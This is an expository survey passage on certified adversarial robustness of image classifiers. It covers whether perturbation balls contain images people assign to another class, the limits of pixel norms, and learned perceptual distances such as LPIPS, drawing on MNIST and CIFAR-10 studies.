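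The theoretical paper *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) assumes a much wider gap. It divides its whole input space into two classes that are at least 2δ apart, where δ is the perturbation radius. It justifies this by comparing the CIFAR-10 separation of 0.21 with a radius of 8/255. The assumption can hold only if the input space excludes the images between the classes, but a perturbation ball may contain some of those images.

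One reply is to restrict the assumption to the chosen images around which a verifier certifies balls. These may all be far from any human boundary, even though other images are not. Related work on whether robust classifiers exist supports this restriction. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, note that people are quite robust at visual tasks, and show that the existence of a robust classifier depends on whether the data are concentrated in a small part of the input space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) explains that concentration is necessary but not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Photographs probably are concentrated in this way, since almost all possible images look like static. But a classifier in use receives images that nobody has selected, and some may be close to a human boundary.

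The other reply is to let the network abstain. Leino and colleagues observe that a network that uses more than one class cannot be locally robust everywhere, for much the same reason that no radius works for people. They add an output, ⊥ (distinct from the oracle's ⊥), which means the network cannot certify its answer. They call a network globally robust at ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same class or gives at least one of them ⊥.

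To build such a network, they compute a bound Kᵢ on how much the score of class i can change per unit of distance. If class j has the highest score, the score for ⊥ is the largest value of

yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

among the other classes, where yᵢ is the score of class i. This adds to a rival's score the most that it could gain on class j anywhere in the ball. If class j still scores higher, no rival can overtake it and the answer is certified. Otherwise the network abstains. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, their network gave a correct and certified answer for 58.4% of test images. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with about 42 minutes for an earlier method.

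Abstention handles inputs near the network's boundary, but people may draw the boundary elsewhere. In the one-pixel example, network B switches from "dark" to "light" at 0.60. With ε = 0.05, it would abstain between 0.55 and 0.65 but certify "dark" at 0.52, where people see a light image. A network that switched at 0.50, as people do, would abstain between 0.45 and 0.55 and classify all other inputs correctly.

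## The case that balls in use contain images of another class

Measurements of class separation compare only collected images, but a perturbation ball contains many others. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues searched the balls for images of another class by altering handwritten digits from MNIST within fixed distances and asking people to read the results. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, people saw a different digit in 88% of the images that a researcher had edited by hand. A network that classifies the original correctly and has a certificate for the ball must misclassify every image in it that people read as a different digit.

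### Why no radius avoids both errors

In the one-pixel example, ε*(x) was the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class. For an image x with human class y, Tramèr and colleagues define it as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : 𝒪(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

Here Δ is a change to the image. Let x₂ be the image that the smallest class-changing Δ produces. Suppose that another image, x₁, is farther from x than x₂ is, but people still put it in class y. A photograph shifted slightly sideways is usually such an image. Now take a network that classifies x correctly:

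- If it is robust at a radius of ε*(x) or more, its ball contains x₂. It gives x₂ the class y, which is an invariance error.
- If it is robust only at a smaller radius, x₁ lies outside the ball. The network may be right about x₁, but nothing guarantees it, so a sensitivity error is possible.

A network that agreed with 𝒪 everywhere would make neither error. The trade-off arises because robust training pushes a network to give the same answer throughout a ball, even when the ball contains images that people put in another class.

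Jacobsen and colleagues gave an example in 2019 with a photograph of a tennis ball. One altered version looks almost the same as the original and lies at an ℓ2 distance of 24.3. Another has a strawberry where the tennis ball was, at a distance of only 23.2. A network that is robust at 24.3 has to ignore the strawberry. (They admit that the photograph is ambiguous, since it shows two objects.)

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma using a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, blur and stronger colours can change the photograph by 240/255 under ℓ∞ and leave the rose hip recognisable, while another change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. The paper adds that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness.

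### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that doesn't need access to any network. To alter an 8, for example, a program takes MNIST training images of other digits, which are 28 pixels wide, and rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, and shears and resizes them. It looks for a version that is close to the 8, such as a 3 whose strokes mostly coincide with it. Then it changes the pixels of the 8 towards those of the 3, within the limit set on the norm of the change.

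Under ℓ0, the aim is to change few pixels. The program marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, groups them into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters. A generative network trained to produce digits scores how much each result looks like a real digit. In one published example, three clusters separate an 8 from a 3, and changing one of them is enough to turn one digit into the other. The successful images differ from their originals in 26 of 784 pixels on average.

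An ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel change by at most ε. If blank paper is 0 and ink is 1, then at ε = 0.3 an existing stroke can fade only to 0.7 and a new one can reach only 0.3. At ε = 0.4 the two strokes can reach 0.6 and 0.4, and look much more alike. At ε = 0.5 the ball around every image would contain the same uniform grey square.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each read 100 digits, half of them unaltered. All readers gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so careless reading can't explain the results for the altered images. An attack counted as successful if more than 70% of readers agreed on a new digit.

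| Norm and radius | Altered by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, no fixed radius | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The rates for the program are slightly uncertain. For ℓ0, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new digit, 34 with the original digit and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107 although there were only 100 images. In the text of the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, an earlier version of the study, the 55 is 48, which brings the total to 100. For ℓ∞ at 0.3, the same text has 14 instead of 21. The higher figures may include images for which the new digit was the most common answer but made up less than 70% of answers.

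The same-class assumption also fails when people can't agree on any digit, so the more relevant figure is how often they kept the original digit. According to the 2019 paper, they kept it for 34 of the 100 ℓ0 images and 74 of the 100 ℓ∞ images at 0.3.

All these results understate how often balls contain another class. One relabelled image shows that the assumption fails for a ball, but a failed attempt may only mean that the program chose a poor edit. At 0.4, a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program.

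### Certified and wrong

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) describes a training method that computes bounds on the network's scores across the ball, much as a verifier does, and adjusts the network to improve the worst case. On MNIST at radius 0.4, the trained networks gave correct and certified answers for 87.3% to 87.9% of test images, depending on the training settings.

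Tramèr and colleagues ran one of these networks on their altered digits. For 96% of the 100 program-made images at radius 0.4, the network gave the original digit's label. Its labels matched people's on 63% of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%), but on only 12% of the 50 images edited by hand, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

These figures follow almost entirely from people's answers, since a certified network gives the same answer throughout the ball. People relabelled 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones, so only 63% and 12% kept their original label. Any other network with certificates for the same balls would do just as badly, however it was trained.

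The proofs are mathematically correct, as Tramèr and colleagues stress, but the 87% is not the share of test images for which the network is right throughout the ball. If the hand-edited images are typical, the network is right throughout the ball for at most about one certified image in eight.

### Comparing networks by robustness

Tramèr and colleagues also tested networks without certificates, using only the images that people had relabelled. The table compares three of these networks. The undefended network had no robust training. Binary-ABS turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image.

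| Network | Accuracy under ordinary attack, 0.3 | Same, 0.4 | Agreement with people on relabelled images, 0.3 | Same, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS converts each pixel to blank paper or full ink before classifying the image, so it can miss changes that people see. If a new stroke is added at brightness 0.4 and an original stroke is dimmed to 0.6, this thresholding erases the new stroke and restores the original one. The network then receives the original digit, while people see the grey strokes and read a different one. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues used this kind of thresholding as a simple example of a network that is extremely robust but easy to fool.

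Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people about the relabelled images. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under ordinary attack at 0.3, yet it made more invariance errors there than the undefended network. Training therefore made networks invariant beyond the training radius but mostly did not protect them from attacks there. This result does not show that the same-class assumption fails at 0.1, because the relabelled images were 0.3 or 0.4 from their originals.

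The comparison between networks is weaker evidence than the human study. At radius 0.3 it uses about 21 relabelled images, so the undefended network's 33% is about seven images. The result also depends heavily on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on none of the relabelled ℓ∞ images and on 54% of the ℓ0 images, where two of the robust networks agreed slightly more often. The one used in 2020 agreed on 33% and 80%. It is therefore uncertain how much robust training reduces agreement with people, but this does not affect the finding that people relabel images inside the balls.

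### Why class separation does not prevent this

Balls of radius 0.3 can meet only if their centres are within 0.6 of each other. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart, so the balls around them never meet. Test images are at least 0.812 from any training image with another label, so their balls don't meet even at radius 0.4. People still give some images inside these balls a different label from the image at the centre.

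There is no contradiction, because the relabelled images are not in the dataset. Suppose x is a test image of a 3, and x′ is a version at distance 0.3 that people read as a 5. Since x is at least 0.812 from every 5 in the training set, the triangle inequality implies that x′ is at least 0.812 − 0.3 = 0.512 from each of them. So x′ is closer to the original 3 than to any of those 5s.

MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so images of two different digits almost always contain a pixel where one has ink and the other has none. One such pixel is enough to put them far apart under ℓ∞. The separation of 0.737 is probably due more to this contrast than to how different the digits look. The altered images have grey strokes, which are rare in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of such centred, straightened digits might not include the altered images.

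The theorem about r-separated classes still holds, but it guarantees much less once each class includes every image that people would recognise as belonging to it. If x′ counts as a 5, the 3s and the 5s are at most 0.3 apart, and the theorem guarantees an accurate and robust classifier only up to a radius of 0.15. Yang and colleagues note that their theorem applies to whole distributions, while their measurements cover only actual data. A certificate also covers images that nobody would ever collect.

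### Features that are too robust

Separation explains how an overly robust network can fit its training images, but not why it also does well on new test images even though it ignores some of what people look at. Tramèr and colleagues argue that datasets contain features that predict the label and survive large changes, but don't determine what people see. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count helps to recognise an 8 in MNIST, though people don't define an 8 by how much ink it uses. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects the count, because most pixels are close to 0 or 1.

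They make the argument precise with an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers, of which two matter here:

- The first is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true class.
- The second is +1 or −1. In the world at large its sign matches the class barely more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time. In the dataset it matches about 95% of the time, because whoever collected the data removed unusual cases.

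A classifier that uses only the second number is about 95% accurate on the dataset. Flipping the sign of that number takes a change of at least 1, so the classifier keeps the same accuracy under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.99. But a change of just over ½ flips the first number and with it the true class. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.99 can therefore make the classifier wrong about every input it had classified correctly, without changing any of its answers. Tests on the cleaned data would not reveal the problem if they kept the original labels for the changed inputs.

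### Beyond handwritten digits

The evidence from MNIST is limited. It comes from one dataset of small grey images. The radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are three and four times the 0.1 that Yang and colleagues list as typical for MNIST, and about ten times the 8/255 common for colour photographs. The highest success rate also depends on images that a researcher edited by hand.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to be strongly robust at large radii. They expect the same trade-off on other datasets once networks trained on them are robust enough. The radii were also in use, since the paper on the certified network reports results at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A certificate covers every image in the ball, so hand-edited images are valid evidence about what it covers. But the edited digits provide no direct evidence about a radius of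 0.1 on MNIST or 8/255 on photographs.

For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give two examples from ImageNet. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changes it by 22. Random noise of the same size is barely visible. They conclude that any dataset with small objects will have this problem, because covering a small object doesn't take a large ℓ2 change. These distances are large, however. If the photographs have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 change of 19 is equivalent to changing every colour value by 12 or 13 out of 255. Replacing an object also changes some pixels almost completely, so the new image would lie far outside an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255.

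Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had already shown in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that networks can ignore changes of class in photographs, but they set no limit on the distance between images. They built a network that can run backwards from its output to an image. Part of the output contains the class scores, and the rest is not used for classification. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the rest of the output from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. They attributed this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but does not reward it for using the rest.

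Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found similar failures in ordinary networks. Their program changes a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, avoiding directions that would lower the network's confidence in "goose". People see the final image as a dog, but the network classifies it as a goose with high confidence. Adversarially trained networks made the same mistake. These images are far outside the usual balls, so no certificate at a normal radius covers them. A search without a distance limit is also too easy, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, because any 8 that a network misclassifies as a 3 would count as an altered 3.

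*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger support, from graphs instead of images. It studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network, partly by their connections. An attacker may add or remove a few connections. The graphs were generated from known probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the most likely class of a node after each change instead of asking people. For most nodes, the changes that researchers usually allow included many that altered this class. All the networks tested kept their answers beyond the point where the most likely class changed. One reason is that many nodes have so few connections that an attacker limited to a few changes can remove them all. The problem therefore isn't peculiar to MNIST, although a limit on the number of changed connections resembles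 ℓ0 more than ℓ∞.

### Training against both errors

One way to make networks respond to changes that matter to people is to train them on altered images with the labels people give. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried this on MNIST. They made 500 images with the program from Tramèr and colleagues and had ten people label them. They tested on 100 hand-edited images from the earlier study.

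| Training | Unaltered images | Sensitivity attacks at 0.3 | Hand-edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of altered image together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds together recovered more than half of the accuracy that adversarial training had lost on the hand-edited images, but gave up about ten points against ordinary attacks. Training on one kind after the other worked less well. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with labels that the program had assigned, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. They caution that training was unstable and that they tested only one dataset and one way of making the images.

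Tramèr and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't need new human labels. They rotated and shifted the training digits before adding the usual worst-case change, to discourage the network from relying on accidental regularities. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but at large radii they still did worse than the undefended network.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* addresses this conflict on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, an altered frog can look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still requires the answer "frog". Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced one network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 81% to 65%. Contradictory labels may explain part of this drop, though larger changes are also harder to resist when the labels are right. The paper's method relaxes this requirement for images altered by more than 12/255.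 For some of them, the training target is a mixture of the network's answers to the original and to a heavily altered version. The largest network trained this way had 58.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for a leading earlier method. The two had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images.

The researchers noticed that low-contrast photographs seem to change class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones, so a single radius may be too large for some images and needlessly small for others. But they judged this from examples, and no one labelled the images used in training. The method uses the network's classification of a heavily altered image in place of a person's, so it can't correct the network where a person would classify the image differently.

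## The case that pixel distance picks out the wrong images

A smaller radius removes images of other classes from a perturbation ball, but it also removes images that people put in the same class as the centre. Some researchers conclude that no radius is right, because pixel distance selects the wrong images.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) separates two parts of this complaint. A small distance is necessary for similarity if every image that looks similar to x lies within the radius. It is sufficient if every image within the radius looks similar to x. The same-class assumption is a form of sufficiency. If only necessity fails, a certificate can still be correct for the whole ball, but it doesn't cover many images that the network should classify the same way.

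### What a one-pixel shift does to the norms

Take a picture of 32 by 32 pixels whose left half is black and whose right half is white. If the scene moves one pixel to the left, a single column of 32 pixels turns from black to white and nothing else changes. Each of those pixels has three colour values, which go from 0 to 1, so the norms are

ℓ0 = 32 pixels, ℓ2 = √(32 × 3) ≈ 9.8, ℓ∞ = 1.

Raising every colour value by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of only 1.74. The spatial shift has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, so any ℓ∞ ball big enough to include the shifted picture also contains every possible image.

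Photographs have softer edges, but the distances are still large. Sharif and colleagues measured how far two small photographs, of a dog and a horse, were from slightly shifted and rotated versions of themselves. The distances were at least 0.87 under ℓ∞ and 15.83 under ℓ2, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.87 is useless for verification, because for every other photograph it contains a copy that is within 0.13 of the original at each colour value.

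Networks do misclassify such images. One classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks made robust to ℓ∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. A certificate at 8/255 cannot rule out these errors, because the images lie outside the ball.

Perturbation balls also leave out ordinary new images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* measures the ℓ∞ distance between MNIST digits with the same label. In every class, even the closest two are more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest MNIST radius in the 2021 verification contest. Certifying every training image at that radius would therefore cover none of the test images.

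A norm can also put images of different classes closer together than two versions of the same image. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists the closest pairs of different MNIST digits under several norms, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The table compares two of these pairs with a change of 0.25 to every pixel, which still leaves a digit readable. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the pixel changes.

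| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a 3 to a 7 (closest pair under ℓ0) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| From a 7 to a 9 (closest pair under ℓ1) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Every pixel by 0.25 | 784 | 196 | 7.00 | 0.25 |

This 7 is closer to a 9 than to a noisy copy of itself under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, while the noisy copy is closer under ℓ∞. Goodfellow concludes that some norms are better than others for deciding how far a label carries over to nearby images, but adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better than ℓ∞ on other examples. The shifted black-and-white picture is one such example, because only 32 of its 1,024 pixels change.

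### Whether norms predict what people see

Sharif and colleagues tested three norms on 399 people recruited online in the United States. Each person saw 25 images and chose the best of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images altered to fool a network without misleading people. A third group saw images that were about as far from their originals but were meant to mislead people too.

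For MNIST, a researcher made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. For CIFAR-10, a program made both kinds of altered image, pushing one kind towards higher structural similarity (SSIM) with the original and the other towards lower. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images in small windows.

| Norm and distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to mislead people too |
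|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages show how often people chose the original label. In each row, the two altered sets are about equally far from their originals, yet people's accuracy differs by 32 to 94 percentage points. No threshold on these norms could include one set and exclude the other.

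The ℓ0 result is the clearest evidence that people saw a different class. People were almost as confident about the misleading digits as about the unaltered ones (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), and the majority never chose the original digit. With the ℓ∞ photographs, confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04, so many of them may just have become hard to recognise.

These distances are much larger than most verifiers use for photographs. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an ℓ2 distance of 6 is more than 40 times the 36/255 at which Leino and colleagues certified their network. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower thresholds might rule out changes that mislead people. Their study is good evidence that norms are a poor guide to what people see, but it does not show that small balls contain images people would assign to another class.

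In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had. They then tested norms without choosing a threshold. They recruited 68 people, of whom 42 passed every attention check. Participants used the arrow keys to increase ten kinds of change to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, stopping when they could just notice each change. If a norm measured visibility, all the just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same norm.

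The norms of the just-noticeable changes varied widely. On the panda, the median ℓ1 norm was about 120 times as large for an attack pattern as for scattered dots. On the cat, people noticed a change to a small central rectangle at 35 steps out of 255, but a change to a much larger square at 12 steps, so the threshold was not a fixed ℓ∞ norm either.

One comparison counts against the whole family of norms at once. If s colour values each change by an amount a, the norm with exponent p is

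a × s^(1/p).

Two changes that affect the same number of values should therefore become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the photograph of the cat. The median participant noticed the changes at 62 steps when they were scattered and at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes.

This experiment measured whether people notice a change, not whether they see another class. Someone can notice that a cat's eyes have changed slightly and still see a cat. But the experiment weakens the argument that nobody can see changes as small as 8/255, so the same-class assumption must hold there. The median participant noticed a change to a 101-by-101-pixel square of the panda image at only 6 steps. The conditions made changes easier to detect, since participants knew the image was changing and could go back to the original.

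In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) showed twenty people an image and up to 20 altered versions of it, and asked them to pick the five most similar to the original. They used ten images of traffic signs and CIFAR-10 objects. On average, a participant's selection differed from the group's average by 0.73 of a choice, while the five images closest under ℓ1 differed from it by 1.18. So people agreed with one another more than with ℓ1, but the gap was less than half a choice out of five, and the comparison did not include ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

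Salamati and colleagues also used people's choices to attack networks. A program generates altered images and shows a person only those that the network no longer assigns to the original class. The person picks the ones closest to the original, and the program uses these to generate the next batch. On an MNIST network trained for robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, this search succeeded 73% of the time, counting only images that people still read correctly. The fast gradient sign method, limited to the training radius, succeeded 10% of the time. The search had no such limit, so its images may lie outside the ball. Its success rate shows how often a network can misclassify images that people read correctly, but it does not show that the network fails inside the ball.

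### Why a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues define what it would mean for a distance to match human classes. In their Definition 3, a distance is aligned with the oracle 𝒪 if, for any image x of class y,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever 𝒪(x₁) = y and 𝒪(x₂) ≠ y.

In words, every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of another class. Their Lemma 4 states that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with 𝒪. The proof first turns an aligned distance into a classifier:

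1. Choose one labelled image from each class and call them a₁, a₂ and so on. For CIFAR-10, this takes ten photographs.
2. Given a new image x, compute its distance to each chosen image and return the label of the nearest.
3. Suppose people put x in class y. Then a_y has the same class as x, and every other chosen image has a different one.
4. By the definition, dist(x, a_y) < dist(x, aⱼ) for every other class j. The nearest chosen image is therefore a_y, and the returned label y is correct.

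To also recognise images that people assign to no class, we have to treat ⊥ as a class and choose an example of it, such as a patch of static.

The proof also shows the converse, that a perfect classifier f gives an aligned distance. Define the distance between two images as 0 if f gives them the same class and 1 if it does not. A ball of radius ½ around a photograph of a cat then contains all pictures of cats and nothing else, so a certificate for that ball would prove that the network recognises every picture of a cat. But anyone who could compute this distance would already have f and would not need the network.

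Definition 3 requires more than a good measure of similarity. In the one-pixel example, people call a brightness below 0.50 dark. A dark image at 0.40 is 0.35 away from another dark image at 0.05, but only 0.11 away from a light image at 0.51. The difference in brightness is therefore misaligned, although it is a sensible measure of how similar two images look. Any distance that grows gradually with the difference in brightness has the same problem near the boundary.

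Human judgements of similarity would probably be misaligned too. A cat on a sofa can look more like a dog on the same sofa than like a close-up of another cat. Every practical alternative to pixel norms is likely to be misaligned to some degree, so misalignment alone is no reason to reject pixel norms.

### Learned perceptual distances

SSIM, an alternative to pixel norms, compares larger features of the images, but it can score similar images too low and different images too high. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly transformed version, where 1 means identical. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of them and its noisy copy scored 0.77. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM also did not fit their data on just-noticeable changes. The best approximation they tested was a pixel norm with p = 3.

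LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a widely used measure from 2018, relies on a neural network. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, explain how it works. Both images go through a network that engineers have already trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet. At each of several layers, the network produces a list of activations for every position in the image. LPIPS multiplies the activations by a set of weights, subtracts one image's list from the other's, and adds up the squared differences. It averages these sums over the positions and adds the averages for all the layers:

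d(x, x₀) = Σⱼ (1 / HⱼWⱼ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wⱼ ⊙ (oⱼ(x) − oⱼ(x₀))‖²

Here oⱼ(x) is the list of activations at one position of layer j, and the inner sum runs over all Hⱼ × Wⱼ positions. The operation ⊙ multiplies each activation by its own weight in wⱼ. The weights were trained on the judgements of people who saw an image and two distorted versions of it and said which version was closer to the original.

LPIPS predicts such judgements better than pixel distance does. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, selected 12,227 cases in which all five people had picked the same version. LPIPS matched their choice in 92.4% of cases, and ℓ2 in 79.7%. The test favours LPIPS somewhat, because its weights come from judgements in the same collection.

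In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS to define a region for robustness. With φ(x) as the list of all weighted activations for x, the region contains every x′ for which

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε.

They trained networks on worst-case images from this region, much as ordinary adversarial training uses worst-case images from a ball. According to Ghildyal and Liu, the 2021 work gives evidence that the region includes nearly all the images produced by ordinary norm-bounded attacks and small spatial distortions. If so, the region avoids the most obvious failure of pixel balls.

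But LPIPS depends on a network, and small changes to an image can distort that network's output too. Ghazanfari and colleagues took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and searched for changes of at most 0.05 under ℓ∞ that would maximize the LPIPS distance from the original. Nearly all the altered images ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5, where people are supposed to see a difference, yet Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible.

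Ghildyal and Liu tested several measures in a similar way. They took cases in which a measure and the people had picked the same version, then altered that version until the measure preferred the other one. In one test, they could change every colour value by just under 4/255. In another, they could change only one pixel, by any amount. DISTS is another learned measure, designed to compare structure and texture.

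| Measure | Agreement with people | Reversed by small changes | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

DISTS agreed with people almost as often as LPIPS did, and small changes reversed its judgements much less often. A measure can therefore be accurate without being as fragile as LPIPS, although one pixel was enough to reverse most of the DISTS judgements.

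Ghildyal and Liu also tested other measures on images that had fooled LPIPS. The strongest combination of changes reversed only 13% of the correct judgements made by a version of LPIPS redesigned to tolerate small shifts. This result may be misleading, because another learned measure, WaDIQaM-FR, did about equally well on these images, with 11% reversed, but Ghildyal and Liu reversed nearly all its judgements when they attacked it directly.

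*R-LPIPS* tries to fix the problem with adversarial training. It learns its weights from the same human judgements, but an attacker alters one of the distorted versions during training. On one group of distortions, an attack at 8/255 reduced LPIPS's score for agreement with people from 83.5 to 70.0, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0 to 75.2. Ghazanfari and colleagues then searched for errors within an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5. The accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks trained on LPIPS regions fell to 0.0% and 0.2%, compared with 2.1% and 9.8% under the strongest LPIPS-based attack. Training on LPIPS regions thus gave almost no protection in R-LPIPS regions, even though both are supposed to contain images that look alike.

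In most of these experiments, the learned distance is too large for images that look alike. An LPIPS region then leaves out images that it should include, but a certificate for it can still be correct. The region may also contain images that people class differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that in networks without robust training, images of different classes often have very similar features at a given layer, but that such pairs are hard to find in robust networks. LPIPS normally uses a network without robust training, but it compares several layers at once, including early ones that still follow the pixels closely, which should make such pairs rarer. Researchers could test this by searching an LPIPS region for images of another class and showing them to people, as Tramèr and colleagues did with pixel balls.

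Verifying a network on such a region is also harder than on a pixel ball. An ℓ∞ ball gives the verifier a simple range for each colour value. For an LPIPS region, the verifier must account for both which images the feature network places within ε of the original and how the classifier labels them. A proof would show that the classifier gives the same answer for every image whose activations in the feature network are similar to the original's. Whether people see one class in that region would depend on the feature network, which can itself be attacked.

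### Activation patterns as specifications

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* replaces the ball with a region that depends on the classifier's activations. In the networks it studies, a neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. The method uses a neural activation pattern, a record of which neurons are usually active and which are usually inactive for images of one class.

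To find the pattern for the digit 1, a program runs all the training images of 1s through the network and counts how often each neuron is active. The user chooses a threshold δ. If δ is 0.99, the program puts neurons active for at least 99% of the images into a set A, puts those active for at most 1% into a set D, and ignores the rest. An image follows the pattern if it activates every neuron in A and none in D.

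A lower δ makes the pattern stricter, because more neurons qualify. Each neuron in the pattern may have a few exceptions among the training images, and an image that is an exception for even one neuron does not follow the pattern. That is why far fewer than 99% of the 1s follow the pattern at δ = 0.99. The table gives the figures for the 10,000 MNIST test images. The last column shows how often an image follows the pattern of a digit other than its label.

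| δ | 1s that follow the pattern for 1 | All digits that follow their own pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 99% | 97% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 78% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 29% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 11% | 8% | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, a verifier proved that the network classifies as 1 every input that follows the pattern for 1, however far it is from any training image. It also proved that no input follows the patterns of two digits. The proof for the digit 1 covers 84% of the test images of 1s, while balls of radius 0.05 around the training images cover none.

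Users can also combine a pattern with a ball and verify only the images in both. Around one image of a 1, the verifier found counterexamples of three classes within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2. None of them followed the pattern at δ = 0.99, so the network passed verification on the combined region. The network still makes those errors, and some of the images may look like clear 1s to people, but the specification no longer includes them. On CIFAR-10, the combined method verified three of seven difficult images at a radius of 0.12, but it checked each against only one wrong class.

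Using an activation pattern still requires the same-class assumption. The certificate shows that the network is right only if people would see a 1 in every image that follows the pattern. The 84% is the share of 1s that follow the pattern. It doesn't measure what share of the images that follow the pattern people would call a 1, and test images provide little evidence about that because they are a tiny sample of such images.

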